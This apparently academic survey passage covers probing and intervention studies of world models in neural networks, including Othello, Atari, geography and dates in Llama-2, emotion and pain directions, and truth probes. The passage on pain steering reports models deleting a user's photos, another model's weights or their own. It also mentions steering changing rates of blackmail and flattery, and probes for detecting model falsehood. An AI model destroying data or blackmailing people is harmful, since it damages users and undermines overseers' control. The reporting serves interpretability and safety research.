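Researchers often score an explanation by the share of patches that change the network's answer as predicted. This score relies on different variables occupying separate sets of activations, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) warns that they may not do so in real networks. In a network with superposition, a patch meant for one feature can change the readings of others.

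## Networks trained on games and other small worlds with known rules

An intervention is easiest to judge when researchers know exactly how the output should change. In board games they do, because a short program can list the legal moves for any position, including positions that no real game could reach. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only to predict moves also represents the state of the board. Other researchers have since repeated, corrected and extended the experiment, making it the best-documented case of a world model inside a network.

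### A network that reads lists of Othello moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change the colour of several discs, so a disc's colour depends on much of the game's history.

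Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares such as A4 and H6, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. They trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nothing in the input showed that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training, the network's first choice of next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. A second network was trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. It cannot have memorised those games, though its training data may have included some of the same positions, reached through other openings.

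To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would misclassify 47% of squares. Linear probes reduced the error to 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network and to 20.4% at best on the trained one, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer reduced it to 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

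*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, not the network, had computed the board. The result from the untrained network partly answers this concern. That network's random layers preserve some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not reconstruct the board from it. The probe might still have done some of the computation when applied to the trained network.

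The interventions were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a position and a disc to change, then used gradient descent to adjust the network's activation until the probe reported the new colour. They edited the activation at the latest move, starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later one, because later layers partly restored the original disc. They then compared the legal moves in the altered position with the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorised replies to those positions, so its later layers must have computed the legal moves from something that the edit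 had changed.

### Why "mine" works where "black" fails

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes classified the squares almost perfectly. The table gives the share of squares that each probe got right.

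| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| One hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". A legal move needs an empty square, then one or more of your discs in a line, then one of mine. A network that encoded black and white would need a second version of every rule with the colours swapped.

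A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. "Black" is therefore the XOR of "mine" and "white to move", which no hyperplane can separate when the two properties lie along separate directions. To see how badly a linear probe fails, let m be 1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then c = mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If the activation carries m and t separately, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form

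αm + βt + b.

Because m² and t² are always 1, multiplying this score by the colour gives αt + βm + bmt. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, each of these terms averages to zero, so the score is uncorrelated with the colour whatever weights the probe uses.

The size of the error fits this explanation. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would misclassify about 23.5% of squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, and Nanda and colleagues' version misclassified about 25% from the second layer onwards. A linear probe can do slightly better than guessing because the player who has just moved has also gained discs.

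A hidden layer needs only two units to compute a disc's colour, since ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The concern about the non-linear probes was therefore partly justified. They probably computed the colours themselves, but from two properties the network already represented linearly, so they did not have to work out the board from the moves.

The new labels also simplified the interventions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent and 2.72 without an intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 and 2.73. In this network, the probe's directions also work for steering, which is not always true, as the example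 of "cat" and "happy" showed.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers should not project their preconceptions onto a network. They give the example of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a unit in a network encoded this square, one researcher could call it a non-linear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of the squared distance that appears in the law of gravity.

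This flexibility also creates a risk, since researchers who try enough labels will eventually find some that suit a linear probe. The risk is small in the Othello case because one change of labels worked for all 64 squares on 1,000 held-out games and correctly predicted the effects of interventions. The comparison with an untrained network is less convincing. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34% to 37% for that network's probe, which is lower than always guessing "empty", so the probe was probably badly fitted.

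### Where the network uses the board

Much smaller networks also represent the board linearly, though some of them do not use that representation. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time. Linear probes read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where they classified about 90.8% of squares correctly.

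To test whether the networks used this information, Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves and gave the network the second one. They then replaced its activation at a single layer with one that encoded the board after the first move. If the network relied on the board information at that layer, its predictions should have shifted toward those that follow the first move. This happened in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, mainly early in the game. The replacement had no effect in the last two layers, even though probes there classified about 99.5% of squares correctly. It also had no effect in one-layer networks. A four-layer network with one attention head behaved much like the largest network.

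The structure of a transformer suggests why. Only one linear map remains between the last layer and the output, and a weighted sum of the squares' contents cannot test whether a move is legal, because the effect of each square depends on the others. For example, an opponent's disc next to an empty square helps make a move there legal only if one of the player's own discs stands at the other end of the line. A board representation that first appears in the last layer therefore comes too late to determine the moves. Hazineh and colleagues think that the eight-layer network completes its board representation by the middle layers and uses it there. If so, probes near the output detect information that the network no longer uses.

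The network may also have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues identified the first layer where their probes decoded the whole board correctly and the first where the network's top moves were all legal. From around move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often later in the game. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end, so simpler tests may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board in positions after move 30, its predictions still followed the edit, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without it. They suggest either that separate circuits work in parallel or that early layers produce a rough prediction and later layers use the board to correct it.

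A transformer with eight layers cannot update the board one move at a time, as a conventional program would, because a game can take 60 sequential steps. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. Nanda and colleagues found parts of this process. Some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. After the first layer's attention heads, a probe could already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network also linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that direction for one disc changed the predicted moves roughly as if the disc had not flipped, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686.

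### Many local rules and one board

In 2024 Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager examined single units of the Othello network and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 2024 examples. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, a unit in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule as stated does not check whose discs they were, so on its own it will sometimes be wrong.

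Singh and colleagues measured how common such units are. For each unit in the MLP blocks, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 units. When Singh and colleagues replaced such units with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they instead fixed the units at their average values, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

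A second experiment tested whether the units do what their trees describe. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the units that matched the first pattern. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with only the first pattern and 0.76% of positions with only the second. The units are therefore specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

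These rules refer to the board, so they are not evidence against a world model, as readers sometimes take them to be. A typical rule in the later layers applies when one particular square is empty, the next holds an opponent's piece and the one after that holds the current player's piece. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the board state that probes decoded from the network, and these did about as well as trees fitted to the true board. The evidence is consistent with the first five layers computing the board state and the next two applying many small rules to it. An ordinary Othello program would also check each line for each square separately, even though it stores the board.

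The two descriptions would conflict if the rules derived the legal moves directly from the list of moves, or if different rules relied on inconsistent versions of the board. The network's behaviour late in the game suggests that it sometimes uses such direct rules. A collection of rules may also fail in unusual positions, because training corrects a rule only in situations that occur in the training games.

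*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the network's very low error rate, since its first choice can be legal while many illegal moves share a small probability. Cao and colleagues then gave the network games containing illegal moves. Linear probes could detect these moves and distinguish between playing on an occupied square, playing without trapping a disc, and playing out of turn. The activations therefore contain information about whether the game has followed the rules, as well as about the board.

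Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labels. They measured the distance between the activations for successive moves, adjusted it for the stage of the game, and compared the four steps before a move with the four that began with it. Steps tended to be shorter than usual after a violation. This signal distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUC of 0.68, or 0.75 when they measured distance in the entries of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a few active directions. Legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily, and they left the question of causes to later work.

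Vafa and colleagues found a more serious problem in a network trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same position, the network could predict a move after one but not after the other. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A probe that reads the board correctly after each opening does not test whether the network treats the position as the same in both cases.

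### Comparing maps within and between networks

Sixty-four accurate probes also do not show whether the network represents which squares are neighbours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tests this with one structured probe for the whole board. The probe has a vector for each square and combines it with what the square contains, as in the tensor products of fillers and roles described earlier. The square vectors matched the board's rows and columns considerably better than those from two baselines, which tested how much of the pattern came from the probe's design and the statistics of board positions. The baselines produced some of the same geometry, so a board-like pattern alone would have been weak evidence that the network represents which squares are neighbours.

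Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared networks with one another instead of using probes. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven produced an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 5.5%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

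Yuan and Søgaard compared two networks by looking for a linear map from one network's activations to the other's. The unsupervised version of the method used no information about which activations came from the same point in a game. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work had given.

The similarities they list are less conclusive. For networks trained on random games, the unsupervised values range from 72.6% to 97.2%. These figures measure how closely two networks match, and two networks could match without representing a board, for instance because both encode how many moves have been played. The networks compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still produced illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity did not come from having learned the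 rules accurately. The models' vectors for individual squares are more direct evidence. In the examples that Yuan and Søgaard show, the square whose vector was most similar to the predicted square's was next to it on the board.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied agreement between networks in a world where the training tasks could vary, made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained transformers on questions about the cities, such as the distance between two cities, the angle they form with a third, or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. The training data included the answers and a code number for each city, but never the coordinates.

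A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from networks trained on most of the seven tasks, but the arrangement of the activations differed greatly between tasks. Cities formed thread-like structures after training on distances, a two-dimensional sheet after angles, and separate fragments after compass directions. The probe did not reveal these differences because it showed only the directions that Park had fitted to the coordinates. In the network trained on angles, the arrangement was largely fixed after about 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving for much longer.

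Training on several tasks made the networks' representations more alike, even when two networks had no task in common. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that different networks converge on similar representations. Park presents the result as partial evidence for one explanation of this convergence, that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the networks further on questions about them. If a network placed each new city on the map it already had, learning about that city through one task would help with all the others. Including some tasks in the further training kept the new cities off the existing map and made the network worse at generalising. Readable coordinates for the old cities therefore did not guarantee that the network would place new ones on the same map.

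### Chess, hidden states and Atari games

The Othello work began with an idea from chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and found that the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy. They inferred that the models tracked the board, but did not examine how the models represented it. Cao and colleagues report that researchers have since read the board from chess-playing models with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. The designers of AlphaZero, the best-known chess network, built the board and the rules into the system, so finding the pieces in its activations would be unremarkable. The interesting findings about AlphaZero concern strategic concepts that its designers did not build in.

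In Othello and chess, the list of moves determines the position exactly. Text usually leaves facts uncertain, so a hidden Markov process is a closer parallel to it. Such a process moves at random between hidden states, and each state produces tokens with its own probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. These probabilities make up the belief state, which changes with every token according to Bayes's rule.

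Suppose that state A produces the token 0 80% of the time, state B produces it 30% of the time, and the process has a 10% chance of switching state after each token. If both states are equally likely at first, seeing a 0 raises the probability of A to 0.4 / 0.55, or 73%. Allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 68%. Seeing a 1 instead would lower the probability of A to 22%, or 28% after allowing for a switch. The belief state contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones, so computing it would help a network make better predictions.

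With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller region inside it, and applying these maps repeatedly can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on such processes represent the belief state linearly in the residual stream. According to Cao and colleagues, attention builds the right point in the fractal by adding a small correction for each earlier token. These findings extend the idea of a world model from a definite state to a set of probabilities. Because recent tokens largely determine the belief state, it might also be possible to read it fairly well from a wide untrained network. Comparison with such a network is therefore as important here as it was for images.

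In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a world model is a network that researchers train to simulate an environment. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from a random image. The table gives the best R² from a linear probe for each property in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

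| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and score from the pixels, so the results for them are not evidence of learning. The results for the ball are more informative, but in IRIS they come mostly from the part that converts frames to tokens. A probe on that part alone scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles changes over time, which probes on single frames cannot test. In DIAMOND, linear probes do best at the narrowest layer. At one later layer, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scores −0.27 and a non-linear one scores 0.91.

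The gap between trained and untrained models is probably exaggerated. Probes on an untrained model did much worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of about −1.2 for every property, even the paddle. A probe with a well-chosen penalty should not do so badly on new data, but Zhang used the same penalty throughout.

Zhang's interventions also provide weaker evidence than those in Othello. Moving IRIS's activations along a probe's direction changed its predictions, and larger moves changed them more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But large changes in almost any direction would disturb a network's output, and Zhang gives no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the position specified by the edit.

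### From small worlds to language models

Li and colleagues were responding to the claim that networks trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind them. Their Othello result is a counterexample, so the claim does not hold in general. The result does not show how often language models go beyond such correlations, because Othello differs from text in ways that favour learning a world model. The moves contain all the information needed to reconstruct the board, and when games consist of random legal moves, there is almost nothing else worth learning.

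The network trained on championship games chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each square's contents affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal had much effect. In the championship network, many others did too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

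The more strategic task may explain the weaker board, but the smaller amount of data could also account for much of the difference. The championship set contained about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, a GPT-2 network trained on 200,000 random games chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time, while one trained on the championship games did so 5.6% of the time. Language models train on far more text, but any particular fact may appear in only a little of it.

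Othello researchers also had a complete description of the world they were looking for in the network. They could test every square, construct impossible positions and calculate the correct answer for each, yet the first attempt still used the wrong labels for the discs. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model might represent about a city, so a failed probe has more possible explanations, and a successful one covers a much smaller part of what the text describes.

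## Places, dates and truth in language models trained on text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map from the activations of Llama-2, as well as a timeline of historical figures, works of art and news. Nobody can list everything a language model might represent about a city, but a map can be checked against atlases, which record exactly where cities are.

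### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, including places from Wikipedia and public databases and historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through the model, saved the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives R² on held-out names, using activations from 60% of the way through the network.

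| Data set | Names | Llama-2-7B, linear probe | Llama-2-70B, linear probe | Llama-2-70B, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
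| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover most of the information that the non-linear probes found. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

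Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a high R² might not mean the model has a map. Suppose the model only represents which country a place is in, with one direction per country. A probe could use each country's average latitude and longitude as the weights on its direction, and would then place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its labels, but it could still score very well. For example, if one country has cities at longitudes 1 and 3 and another has cities at 19 and 21, predicting 2 for the first pair and 20 for the second gives an R² of 0.99, even though the predictions don't distinguish between cities in the same country.

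Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of all predicted points that lie closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 for ordinary test places to 0.164 for places in a left-out country. When a whole New York borough was left out, the error for places there rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to the 0.5 that random guessing gives. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, and note that a hierarchy of overlapping regions could produce the same result.

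They also found individual units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. In Llama-2-7B, they held one such unit at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This small test is the part of the study that addresses whether the model uses dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but they do not claim to have found a complete one. A set of coordinates does not describe how things change, and they only conjecture that the model uses these coordinates to reason.

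### The same probes on static word vectors

Texts about neighbouring places share words for languages, currencies and weather, so the words that appear near a place's name might reveal its location. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much they reveal by replacing the model's activations with static word embeddings. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and kept Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe and their division into training and test names. Averaging discards word order, and no network processes the name. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the comparison shows what a probe can achieve without the computation it is supposed to detect.

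*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* had already found that some early language models predicted cities' coordinates no better than Word2Vec's static word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that it had used small models and few cities, but they did not test static vectors on their own data.

Barenholtz trained probes on three sets of 300-dimensional static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the 39,585 places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death for the 37,539 historical figures. His probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death, almost exactly the published values. Those on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, reached 0.74 and 0.70. Probes on static vectors therefore reach more than half of the R² of probes on Llama-2, which leaves the remainder to be explained.

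Part of the explanation could be that a model has to put a name together from several tokens. Barenholtz tested this by averaging the vectors that the two language models assign to a name's tokens before any layer processes them. These averages did only about as well as the static embeddings, so most of the improvement comes from processing in the layers.

He also looked for words whose vectors resembled those of places in a particular part of the world. Places farther east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places farther west had vectors closer to the names of American universities. Places farther south were closer to words such as "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of the words gives a coordinate.

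### Countries, centuries and finer positions

The country problem that Gurnee and Tegmark described is large, since about 96% of the variance in the places' latitudes lies between countries. A predictor that is given each place's true country and always guesses that country's average position gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores. For year of death, a predictor given only the century scores 1.00 to two decimal places, because the data span nearly 3,000 years. Any large improvement in R² on these data sets must therefore come mostly from putting more items in the right country or century.

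Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that uses only the country scores zero on this measure. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For dates within centuries, no representation scored above 0.12. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the model's average prediction for that place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the variation within countries in the probe's output was mostly noise.

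Averaged word vectors are identical for places or people that share a name, such as Washington or John Adams. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table covers the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have such a vector. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

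| Representation | Places, R² | Correlation within countries | Median error, km | Year of death, R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
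| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

On dates, the article vectors do about as well as Llama-2. On places, they match the R² of Pythia, the smaller language model, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can cancel the benefit of many precise predictions. The article vectors also have an advantage because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name. He therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough for a high score, not as a fair competitor to a transformer.

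A further analysis by Barenholtz is more favourable to Llama-2 than the weak correlations within countries. He subtracted from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted a new probe. Its R² was at most 0.01, but within countries its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The original probe's fit depended little on this information, which affected only 3% or 4% of the variance. When Barenholtz also removed everything that static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about where a place lies within its country, and averaged word vectors account for only part of it.

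The harshest test left a whole continent out of the training data. For every representation, including Llama-2's activations, predictions for places on that continent were then worse than a constant guess of the continent's average coordinates. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's test on missing countries was easier, since a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data. With a block of death years left out, static vectors again did worse than a constant guess, but Pythia reached an R² of 0.11 and Llama-2 reached 0.19.

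A probe fitted on four continents failed on the fifth, which is evidence against Llama-2 having one direction for latitude and another for longitude that work all over the world. Llama-2 could still have a map with a different shape. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, so a model that placed cities on something like a globe would not have a single straight direction for longitude. Continents may also have their own local directions, as in the hierarchical mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark suggest.

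Barenholtz says that Llama-2's lead could come from a richer set of word associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparisons cannot distinguish the two. He does not claim that language models lack world models. His largest model has 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. He did not reanalyse the American places, artworks or headlines, and his method has no bearing on the experiment with the time unit or on interventions such as those in Othello. He recommends that researchers report any probe result next to the score for static vectors on the same items, and say whether the model's advantage is a better version of the same sorting or a structure that word associations would not provide.

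A defender of the representation view could accept all of Barenholtz's numbers but interpret them differently. Static vectors are also learned from text. If a weighted sum can recover a city's rough position from them, then they represent position by the loosest standard in the opening section, much as older word vectors represented which city is the capital of which country. On this reading, Barenholtz found a crude map in a simpler system. But if that counts as representing geography, then finding that a language model represents geography reveals little about what it has beyond a table of word associations, which is what Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to find out.

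In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a model of space, because each sentence states the relation outright and a probe could succeed by recognising the word "above". Their more interesting claim is that the model's directions for these relations fit together like those in real space, with "below" opposite "above". They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a late layer, the direction for "below" matched the reverse of "above" at 0.98 after they projected the activations onto a few principal components, but at only 0.45 in the full activation space. Similarly, adding the directions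 for "above" and "right" gave nearly the direction for "diagonally above and right" after projection, with similarities around 0.99, but the average over such pairs was about 0.40 before projection.

### Emotion and pain

Barenholtz applied the same test to two claims about internal states. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on that emotion's stories and on the others. Barenholtz reports that the resulting directions predicted what a character was feeling, and that steering along them changed how often the model used blackmail and flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues had told the model not to name the emotion or use a synonym, so that the directions would capture emotions rather than emotion words.

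That precaution removes the emotion word but not the words that often appear near it. A story about a desperate man who has lost his job and faces arrest can omit "desperate" and still contain many of them. Since the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that an independent replication had produced with the same instructions and a different model. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Choosing among the twelve emotions with these vectors was correct 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions made only from the vectors for the emotion words, without any stories, still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

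The result shows that a ban on naming the emotion is a poor control. Barenholtz could not determine how Claude compares, because he had neither the original stories nor Claude's activations. He suggests that evidence about the model itself is more likely to come from another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which one quantity in a scenario changes while the wording stays almost the same.

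Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 language models. They wrote 200 short sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations or nothing in particular. They computed the pain direction as the difference between the means of the two halves, after removing the directions in which the second half varied most. On held-out sentences it separated pain from the rest with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. In Barenholtz's analysis, averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, but only about 0.7 when separating pain from intense positive experiences. The directions from the language models separated pain from those experiences in every model.

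The claim that the direction means pain, and not distress in general, first rested on the direction's low cosine similarity with the directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). Tagliabue and colleagues later pointed out that their method lowers these values. They compute the pain direction by subtracting an average that includes the sentences about fear, which removes much of what pain and fear have in common. When they subtracted only neutral sentences from both, the similarities rose to 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for negative emotion. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors, so neither the large overlap nor the small remaining difference is specific to language models.

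In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with static vectors to find properties that the vectors could not reproduce. The most important was a difference in scores depending on whether the model or the user is suffering. They wrote 420 short conversations, some in which a user insults, gaslights or threatens the model and others in which the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, the first kind scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the second. In four sets of static vectors, the differences were 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44. They also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", which lowered the score in at least 22 of the 25 models although the vocabulary hardly changed.

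The direction responds to something that average word meanings do not explain, but it is less clear that it responds to pain. Messages in which users described a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest of all 21 categories, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues allow for several explanations, but say the result fits their other evidence that physical pain is the least central kind of pain in the models' representations. They interpret the wider pattern as a response to harm aimed at the model. But they acknowledge that, because they read the activations just before the model's reply, the direction could instead track the state of whoever is about to speak.

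Barenholtz's test does not cover the steering experiments by Tagliabue and colleagues, because static vectors have no behaviour to change. Adding the pain direction made all 25 models write about worthlessness and failure in response to neutral prompts. When three Qwen models that had received extra training were steered, they pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. Random directions of the same length had much less effect. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the choices as a breakdown of the models' usual avoidance of harm more than as an attempt to escape from pain. Adding the direction at the layer where they had found it had no effect, so they added it at an earlier one. The experiments therefore show that the direction can change behaviour, but not that the models use it at the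 layer where it separates the sentences best.

### Truth and the word "not"

Other researchers have probed language models for whether a statement is true. As Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that small non-linear classifiers could predict truth from a model's activations better than methods based on its output. Burns and colleagues had earlier searched for such knowledge without using labels, and Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements are linearly separable along a direction that carries over between topics. If a model has a general "truth direction", a probe might detect when the model outputs a statement that its activations represent as false.

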